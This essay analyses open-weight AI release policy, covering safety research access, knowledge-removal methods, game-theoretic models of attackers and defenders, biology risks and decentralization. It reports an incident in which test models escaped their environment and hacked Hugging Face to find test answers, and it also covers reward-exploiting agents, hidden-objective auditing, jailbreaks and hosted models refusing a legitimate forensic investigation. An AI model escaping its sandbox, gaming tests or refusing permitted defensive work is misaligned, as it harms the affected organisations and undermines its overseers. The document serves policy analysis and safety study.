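Miller and colleagues explain that companies could offer researchers much more control through hosted access, but hold back because they worry about their intellectual property, competitors and revenue. These obstacles are commercial, so a government or a large customer could in principle overcome them. The claim that hosted access can't replace weights is therefore true of the access companies offer now, but much weaker when applied to the access they could offer.

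Even a well-designed interface leaves the provider in control of the model. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Under such a policy, researchers testing a hosted model can't be sure they are seeing its normal behaviour. A researcher with a copy of the weights doesn't have this problem, and can publish an embarrassing result without risking the access needed for the next experiment.

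Government institutes such as AISI partly address this, since a company has more reason to be honest with a government than with a graduate student. But there are few of them, and they choose their own questions. Programmes that vet individual applicants would also struggle to serve nearly as many researchers as now use open models without asking permission.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that in high-stakes fields, some weights could be released only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict medical databases. This would give selected researchers a stable copy and more independence. But it would also create more places from which the weights could leak, and leaked weights, like released ones, can't be recalled. Running experiments remotely in a secure facility carries less risk of a leak.

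Most researchers may need a facility to study the largest models, even when the weights are open. Few university groups have the chips to run Kimi K3, so most lack the means to study it even with its weights published. Konwinski himself proposes a research commons with enough computing power, staff and money for academics to work on state-of-the-art models. The commons could use open weights or negotiate access to closed ones.

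### From small open models to large closed ones

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the frontier. Chen and colleagues tested their fixes on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Some fixes even transferred between developers' models. One for power seeking, which the agents found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Phi. These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as the Phi model.

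*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier laboratories should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, claims more confidently that safety methods discovered in small open models carry over reliably to much larger proprietary ones. Its main evidence is work by Oozeer and colleagues on steering directions learned in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. When translated to fit a larger model's activations, these directions typically performed within 5 to 10% of directions made for that model, across seven kinds of behaviour. But the translation requires access to the internals of both models, so outsiders can't try it on Claude or GPT.

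The clearest failure to transfer comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). The task was to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Using two small Qwen models, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days.

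The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method. It also says that its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, which is a more general reason for doubt. Only Anthropic could have discovered this failure, because nobody else could train Claude Sonnet 4.

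In August, Anthropic reported applying the search procedure from the ten-failure study to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, the procedure had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The search procedure therefore transferred to the larger model, but the agent looked for new fixes on Opus itself instead of importing the ones that had worked on small models, so those fixes remain untested at that scale.

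No general rule tells researchers which results will hold in larger models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that researchers can predict quite well how a model's basic prediction error falls as the model grows, but that other outcomes may not be as predictable. The sure way to find out is to repeat the experiment on a large model.

Small models are also often poor substitutes for large ones in studying behaviour that takes skill, such as sandbagging or concealing a goal. Researchers work around this by training a model to misbehave and then challenging other people to find out how. *AuditBench* reports that in one such exercise, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model from its auditing game so that outsiders could practise on it too.

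Practice of this kind improves auditing tools, but neither it nor the release of another developer's weights reveals whether a particular closed model has a hidden objective. Publishing Kimi K3's weights lets outsiders audit only that model. The signatories' worry that closed models may fail undetected is reasonable, but the remedy is access to those closed models.

### Research on making open models safer

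In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei doubted that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and called the opposite "at least as likely". He doesn't argue this point separately, since his example is about the difficulty of defending against biological attacks. But he mentions that there may be promising ways to make open models themselves safer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among its priorities and explains why it is difficult. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so developers have to ask how dangerous the model would be after tampering. Training a model to refuse is a shallow safeguard because the model still has the underlying knowledge.

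O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, identical except that for some of them they first removed related documents. The stricter filter discarded 8 to 9% of documents, and the full filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

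O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them further on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Their main weakness was that they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The models were also modest. The researchers trained them only until they correctly answered half the questions on a four-option test of related biology, where guessing would get a quarter right.

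Filtering a subject out of a model's training data removes that knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, presents a way around this called GRAM. The method adds a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the training text is about virology, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but most or all of the new learning goes into the virology group. Deleting that group afterwards removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

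In a test on an 800-million-parameter model with four sensitive subjects, deletion worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and further training on malicious data did not easily restore the knowledge. A rival method that tries to erase knowledge after training did not withstand such further training. Roland and colleagues wanted to allow selective access, with the virology group switched on for a vetted laboratory and off for other people. A developer could also publish the weights without the sensitive groups and keep the complete model on its own servers, which is presumably why Amodei cited the work.

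Roland and colleagues found that removal worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they compared each model with a complete model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Someone planning harm cares about what the published model can do, not how it compares with an unpublished version.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* lists other limits. Nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale, and the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking may be one of them, because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

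Neither project settles the argument between Amodei and the signatories. *Deep Ignorance* came largely from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its models. This supports the view that a wider community can build safeguards, but a closed laboratory helped to develop GRAM. Both teams trained their own small models from scratch, so neither needed anyone to publish a frontier model. Some of this research is also valuable mainly because developers release weights, so counting all of it as a benefit of release would be generous.

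### What one more release adds

Advocates of releasing a new and very capable model for safety research can't fully rely on both the results of past research on small models and the need to study a larger one. If findings carry over well from small models to large ones, researchers can learn most of what they need from small models that are already public. If findings carry over badly, researchers would learn more from a large release, but the existing research on small models is then a poor guide to the benefits of that release.

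Nobody can recall a published model, so restraint from now on would not take away anything researchers already have. Older models also remain useful. Two of the five model families in the August study, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, date from 2024. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few graphics processors.

Dunivin's count supports the same conclusion. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models, many of them small, appeared in 62% of the papers that used several model families. Moonshot's much larger Kimi models appeared in 4.8% of those papers, and in 19 of the 16,125 papers that relied on a single family. The count may understate interest in large models, because it ended before Kimi K3 came out and papers appear months after the experiments they describe. Some researchers who avoid large models would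 presumably use them if they had the hardware.

Releasing large models does have some research value of its own. Independent groups have done safety research on DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier when it appeared, and a capable model may behave in ways that small models don't unless trained to. Small models also go out of date, though a developer can publish a new one without publishing its largest model.

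According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Safety research is one of those benefits, and much of it uses such models, whereas concern about misuse is greatest for the most capable ones. Withholding only the most capable weights would therefore hinder safety research much less than the popularity of open models suggests. It would mainly affect the study of behaviour that only those models show, and how much would depend on whether their developers gave outsiders the deeper access that Casper and colleagues called for in 2024.

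## Whether defenders or attackers gain more from a release

Safety researchers can often make do with small or old models. Network defenders are less able to, because an old model may miss a weakness that an attacker's newer one finds. The signatories of the July letter therefore argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Eight days before the letter appeared, the model-sharing company Hugging Face described an incident that seemed to confirm this.

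### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems using a malicious dataset, which ran commands on one of the company's servers. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters. It left a log of more than 17,000 actions, far too many to review by hand.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's engineers first gave the log to frontier models on commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so the log and the credentials in it did not leave the company. They rebuilt the timeline, identified the credentials the agent had touched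 and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

The agent had encrypted much of its traffic. Hugging Face credits open models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with deciphering most of it, in a timeline published on 27 July and excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This mattered because, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, while reproducing the agent's encryption key recovered four times as many.

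Accounts differ on which models refused. Hugging Face's first post names none. noze reports that Hugging Face's later timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the same two names. Commey cites both documents but describes the providers as unnamed. The best evidence is noze's explicit attribution of the names to the timeline.

Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. Open-weight models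 did not drive the attack, and nothing suggests that publishing more of them would have prevented it.

The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block a legitimate defender at a very bad moment, and that an open model some months behind the frontier can do the work instead, but not how often this happens. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a second team that had security requests refused by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but two anecdotes are too few to estimate a rate. Nobody gave the same log to a hosted model with its safeguards relaxed, so it is also unclear how much depended on GLM-5.2 in particular. Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business is sharing open models, though the refusals are believable.

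Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey describes two arrangements that would meet the same need without a public release. A vetted operator could run a model that its developer has not published, or a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence. A small hospital may find it harder to get into such a programme, and would have to do so before an attack. Weights that anyone can download therefore have a real advantage, but it is smaller than the incident first suggests.

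### Cheap models in attackers' hands

Attackers also use open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks, originally meant for testing an organization's own defences, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

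The NCSC also gave reasons for calm. The attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, their activity was noisy and so easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Its explanation mentions both open weights and illegally resold access to hosted models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had similarly reported in July that open models gave criminals options outside monitored services, while underground markets sold jailbroken models and AI hacking services. If open models disappeared, some of these attackers would buy stolen access instead, though nobody has published an estimate of how many.

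The open models differ most clearly in price. AISI estimated that running a model for 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker who wanted to try attacking 1,000 organizations would pay about $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek.

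The comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because a low price per run matters less when the run makes little progress. On the 32-step network, V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even then. AISI's comparison of short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved is fairer, and there Opus 4.5 still cost $12.50 per task while V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures cover only the use of the model. An attacker also has to choose targets, stay hidden and make money from the result, and AISI's networks had no active defenders.

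Low prices also help defenders, who can use the same models to search their own code for flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to test each patch and get people to install it, while an attacker can profit from a tool that fails against 99 targets and works on the hundredth. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

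Defenders and attackers both use open models, and both gain from lower prices. Which side gains more from one further release depends on what each could have used without it.

### Whom restriction delays

Commey models that question mathematically. In the model, a laboratory offers a capable model only through hosted access. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival's release. Defenders who lack access also look for a substitute. Adversaries find an adequate one at a rate of λS per year and defenders at a rate of λD. Both rates are constant, so someone who has searched for a year without success is no closer to finding a substitute than on the first day. The average wait is 1/λS years for adversaries and 1/λD years for defenders.

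Access counts for less the later it comes. At time t it has a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Someone who finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, so their total discounted access is

∫ e^(−ρt) dt from T to ∞ = e^(−ρT)/ρ.

T is random, with probability density λe^(−λT). The average of e^(−ρT) is therefore

∫ λe^(−λT) e^(−ρT) dT from 0 to ∞ = λ/(λ + ρ).

Dividing by ρ gives the expected access under restriction, which Commey calls exposure:

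A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Someone who has the model from the first day has the largest possible exposure, 1/ρ. Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95, λD at 0.70 and ρ at 0.35.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Exposure under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Exposure after immediate release | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Exposure that release adds | 0.77 | 0.95 |

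Under restriction, adversaries have on average about 0.18 discounted years more access than defenders, which is worth a little over two months of access today. Because A rises with λ, the group that finds substitutes faster has the average advantage at any discount rate. Even at the baseline, though, defenders find a substitute first 42% of the time (0.70/1.65).

Release adds more access for the group that is slower to find substitutes, here the defenders, but that group may still gain less capability. If a model gives a group capability q, and the group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, then release raises its expected capability t years later by qe^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have had no substitute. Suppose λ is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, with q equal to 5 for them and 1 for defenders.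 After one year, release has added 0.68 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.61 to the defenders', so the adversaries gain more even though they find substitutes faster.

It isn't obvious that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders. When a rival developer publishes comparable weights, both sides can download them on the same day. Commey's model can't represent this, because it treats the two searches as independent. Many defenders can also pay for hosted access, while attackers have to hide their activity or buy from criminals. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' expected capability after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders'. Refusals such as those at Hugging Face are one of the few things that would slow well-funded defenders, so the incident is perhaps most useful as evidence about λD, the rate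 at which defenders find substitutes. Estimating λD from it would require knowing how often providers refuse legitimate work and how long it takes to get an exception.

### Opportunists and the threshold for release

Besides sophisticated adversaries, Commey considers opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so restriction keeps nearly the whole capability from them and release gives it to them. The argument that bad actors will get the model anyway may therefore apply to a foreign intelligence service but not to these attackers.

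The case for release improves as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, because they would then have done much of the harm anyway. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the advantage of release over controlled access is

advantage = B + K × A(λS).

K is the harm that sophisticated adversaries do in a year once they have the capability. A(λS) is their exposure under restriction, so K × A(λS) is the harm they would do without a release. B is what release would be worth if these adversaries had no substitute. It includes the gains to defenders and the public, minus the harm from opportunists and the loss from being unable to take the weights back.

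If K = 1 and B = −2 (invented numbers), release is better when the adversaries' exposure is above 2. This requires λS to be above about 0.82, meaning an average wait of less than about 15 months. At the baseline rate of 0.95, exposure is 2.09, so release is better by 0.09. If B were −3, release would be worse at any rate, because exposure can't exceed 2.86. If B were positive, release would be better even if adversaries had no other source.

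A threshold therefore exists only in the middle range, where release is harmful if adversaries have no alternative and beneficial if they already have one. Having many opportunists lowers B and may remove the threshold altogether. Productive defenders raise B, so release becomes worthwhile at a lower λS if each extra maintainer who gets the model protects software that others would have missed.

In the extreme case, an adversary already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one doesn't hinder that adversary but may still deprive defenders, so it can be justified only by the need to keep the model from opportunists and by the fact that a release can't be undone. Some state agencies may already have such models. Fewer criminals do, which is why they buy access from resellers.

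### Four release policies

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities.

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory hosts the model and never publishes the weights.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the public gets safeguarded weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes immediately, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
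- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes immediately with few safeguards.

With the baseline values, Commey's equations split each score into parts. Broad benefits include privacy, competition, local control and resilience. Harm exceeds benefit under every policy, so all the scores are negative and only their order matters.

| Policy | Broad benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries, net of defence | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversibility and delay | Score |
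|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | 0.75 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.955 |

The two middle columns of harm concern attack and defence. Their totals are nearly equal, at 1.69 under controlled access and 1.70 under safeguarded release. Safeguarded release helps defenders against sophisticated adversaries, but added harm from opportunists cancels that gain. It beats controlled access overall only because of its broad benefits. If all four policies brought the same broad benefits, controlled access would come first. On these numbers, security alone doesn't support immediate release, so the case for it has to rest on benefits such as competition and privacy.

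The defender-first window has the lowest combined harm, at 1.44. Selected defenders need about five months on average to put the model to use, while opportunists must wait for the public release. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because the calculation capped the window at two years. The window's lead over safeguarded release is also small, at 0.045.

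All of these inputs are assumptions, and the assumption that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse is doubtful. A single skilled user can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. After that, the safeguards deter only people who haven't heard of the altered copy. If safeguards deter less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse and the other values are unchanged, safeguarded release does worse than controlled access.

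To see how much the assumptions matter, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they change with the range Commey chose for each input. With narrower ranges, controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it came first in 32.3%, nearly level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

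Opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how often controlled access won. That policy won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the broad benefits grew. The speed at which adversaries found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The usual argument about whether adversaries will get the technology anyway is therefore about one of the weaker influences on the result.

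### A race between patches and exploits

Commey's model represents only groups that have a capability or lack it, without patches or exploits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest itself. A laboratory first commits to a release schedule, which determines how capable a model each side has in each round. A defender and an adversary then compete over a set of software vulnerabilities. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond.

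The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and the patch protects only the systems whose owners install it. The adversary has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, which it can then reuse. It can also work out what a shipped patch fixed by comparing it with the old version of the software. In each round, every step except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. Damage in a round is proportional to the share of systems that remain unpatched.

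The main result follows from the adversary having fewer steps to complete than the defender. So giving both sides the same better model doesn't help the defender and can hurt it. Giving the model to the defender first does help, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities.

A simplified race with one flaw and invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each step takes four rounds with the old model and two with the new one. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch and test it, then spend one round shipping it, which takes 13 rounds in total with the old model and 7 with the new. The adversary needs 8 rounds with the old model and 4 with the new to get a working exploit. From the next round on, the adversary does damage each round equal to the share of systems that are unpatched. After the patch ships, another 10% of systems install it each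 round.

| Who has the new model | Damage over 12 rounds | Damage over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Both sides | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| The defender only | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Over 12 rounds, sharing the new model makes things worse. The adversary starts doing damage in round 5 instead of round 9, and the faster patch has too little time to spread. Over 20 rounds, sharing helps, because the patch arrives six rounds sooner and has time to reach most systems. Giving the defender a head start produces the best result in both cases. This is only a toy example, but it suggests that the benefit of a head start is the more robust finding, and that the harm from equal access may depend on how long the contest lasts. Landolt and colleagues' game also has a fixed number of rounds, which they chose to represent the release of one generation of models.

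They calibrate the game with data on real vulnerabilities and with estimates of how well successive frontier models perform each step. The estimates come from a version of the Delphi method, which combines forecasts from a panel of experts, with language models as the experts. Across the range of uncertainty in those estimates, releasing to defenders first is best for both the defender and the laboratory, and the adversary attacks less often. This is reassuring about the uncertainty the panel reported, but it can't rule out errors that the language models share. Their answers are also informed guesses, not measurements of how fast anyone patches.

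Some of the game's other assumptions are deliberately cautious. The defender can see exactly how far the adversary has got, which makes it stronger than a real defender, so the benefit of a head start doesn't come from hiding the adversary's progress. The adversary wants only to do damage and ignores its own costs, so the game gives an upper limit on harm.

### How much a head start is worth

In both models, it is better for defenders to go first, but the advantage is clear in Landolt and colleagues' game and narrow in Commey's baseline. The results differ mainly because the two models treat the adversary's other options differently. In Landolt and colleagues' game, an adversary stays a generation behind until the laboratory releases its AI model. In Commey's model, adversaries keep looking for a substitute, and the defenders' head start ends when they find one.

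Landolt and colleagues model a single defender, who always receives the early copy. In Commey's model, many defenders are outside the selected group and have to wait, and opportunists arrive when the weights become public. Commey also counts the broad benefits that the public misses during the wait, whereas in *The Oracle's Gambit* the laboratory bears the loss from delay. These differences make waiting more harmful, or less useful, than it is in a race between one defender and one adversary.

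Commey gives a formula for the chance that a window works, meaning that selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, it is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

At the baseline, with μ at 2.5, a three-month window works 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. No window can work more than 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first however long the laboratory waits. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window would work 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would hardly help. A laboratory that wants to give defenders a useful head start should therefore consider how fast they can patch at least as much as when to release.

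Landolt and colleagues recount one encouraging example, in which Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. But Mozilla is an unusually good case, because it has skilled engineers and ships its own updates to a browser that people are used to updating. A company that makes hospital equipment may take months to test a patch, and its customers may take years to install it. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that tells government and operators of critical infrastructure about vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixes those vulnerabilities.

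The Mozilla example also shows that a defender-first window does not require open weights while it lasts, because the selected defenders can use a hosted model. Releasing the weights at the end of the window helps the defenders who were not selected. Software has many of them, since thousands of small projects and organizations maintain code that no central team understands well. Helping these defenders is the best security argument for eventually publishing the weights.

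### Biology

Anthropic's reply to the July letter pointed to biology, where attack may be far quicker than defence. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a company can send it to a million machines in a day. A vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, then injected into each person. In 2020, Britain's first vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after the coronavirus genome was published, even with governments spending heavily to speed up the work. Meanwhile, a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker.

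When the cyberattack models are applied to pathogens, the defender's path in Landolt and colleagues' race becomes much longer, so equal access helps the adversary even more. For Commey's formula, suppose that turning a model into working protection takes five years on average and that adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate. Protection would then be ready before a substitute only 17% of the time, even with an endless delay before publication. A short delay may be sensible for a model that finds software flaws, but it would be almost useless for one that helps to design a pathogen. The argument therefore points towards keeping the dangerous capability out of published models permanently.

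One reply is that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which are harder to get than the model. Governments and suppliers can intervene at each of these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A hacking agent, by contrast, can do its whole job on a computer. The extra requirements for a biological attack lower the chance that any one download leads to one. But this reply becomes weaker as models get better at teaching the practical skill, and even a very small chance may be too high when the possible harm is a pandemic.

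Another reply is that withholding a model protects very little when comparable open models are already public. This was a good argument for releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but it doesn't apply to a later model that can do something no public model can, and it won't reassure anyone who thinks the earlier releases were mistakes.

Supporters of openness can also point out that governments can prepare some biological defences before an attack. Better ventilation, protective masks and wastewater monitoring work against many diseases. These measures would narrow the asymmetry whether or not developers publish weights, so they are a weak argument for publishing. Hardly any of them requires the public to have a model with knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. The people who do need one, such as vaccine developers and public-health laboratories, are far fewer than the world's software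 maintainers and easier to identify, so vetted hosted access would exclude fewer useful defenders in biology than in computing.

The reply that concedes most to Anthropic is to publish the model without the dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues and Roland and colleagues tried to do with small models. Nobody has yet shown that their methods work on frontier models. If they do, the biology argument would justify withholding a small part of a model's knowledge instead of all its weights.

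## Decentralization and the concentration of power

Supporters of open weights care about who controls AI as well as what people do with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way users can truly own an AI. It suggests that if AI becomes central to life, owning it could be the difference between being a free farmer and a corporate serf.

That comparison contains two claims. The first is that people who hold a model's weights don't need a company's permission to use it, which is nearly true by definition. An incident in June 2026 showed why this independence matters. The second is that a society is harder for anyone to dominate when many people hold capable models, which is much more difficult to establish.

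### Making models, running them and setting their rules

People who say that open weights decentralize AI may mean that many parties make models, that many run them, or that many decide what rules the models follow.

| Activity | Who does it when a model is closed | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Making models | A few companies with enough chips and money | Other people can adapt the published model, but still can't afford to train a rival from scratch |
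| Running models | The provider and its chosen partners | Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy |
| Deciding the rules | The provider, within its government's laws | Whoever runs a copy can set rules for it |

The effect on running models is easiest to see in data protection. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent users' data to China, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that such measures deal with the hosted service. A German company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines sends no data to China.

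A company that hosts a model sets the rules for its use, including how long customers' data is kept and what the model will refuse to do. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of data from customers who use Claude Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that it has lost goodwill as a result. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can delete its records the same day.

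Open weights give many people the power to change a model's rules, but they often don't use it. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the Chinese Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese models and spread with them. With effort, users can train out some of these controls, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but a school that installs the standard version will probably get the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square.

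Openness spreads the ability to use and modify models more than the ability to make them. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen in June 2026, and Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the basis for its national model. Both governments can run and alter the models they have, but they depend on Alibaba or Google to release better ones to build on.

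Open weights help new developers indirectly, because a company can study or distil a published model for far less than it would cost to build one from scratch. This brings more companies into the business of adapting models, but it doesn't give them the chips to train a frontier model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities. Anthropic offered Fable, which has more safeguards, to the general public and Mythos to a selected group. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's foreign employees.

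The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to the legal and security site Lawfare, the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model itself.

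The administration feared that hostile users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards ("jailbreak" them). Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's tests, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a stake in this account, having just lost its best product. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

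*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and everyone else regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. As Bove notes, the company's planned stock market listing still faced the risk that the government would switch off its models again.

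### What open weights would have changed for a user

If Fable 5 had been an open model, anyone with a copy could have kept using it despite the order. That would have protected customers who depended on the model, but it would also have let hostile users keep using it, which would have defeated the order's purpose. No later agreement between Anthropic and the government could have changed that.

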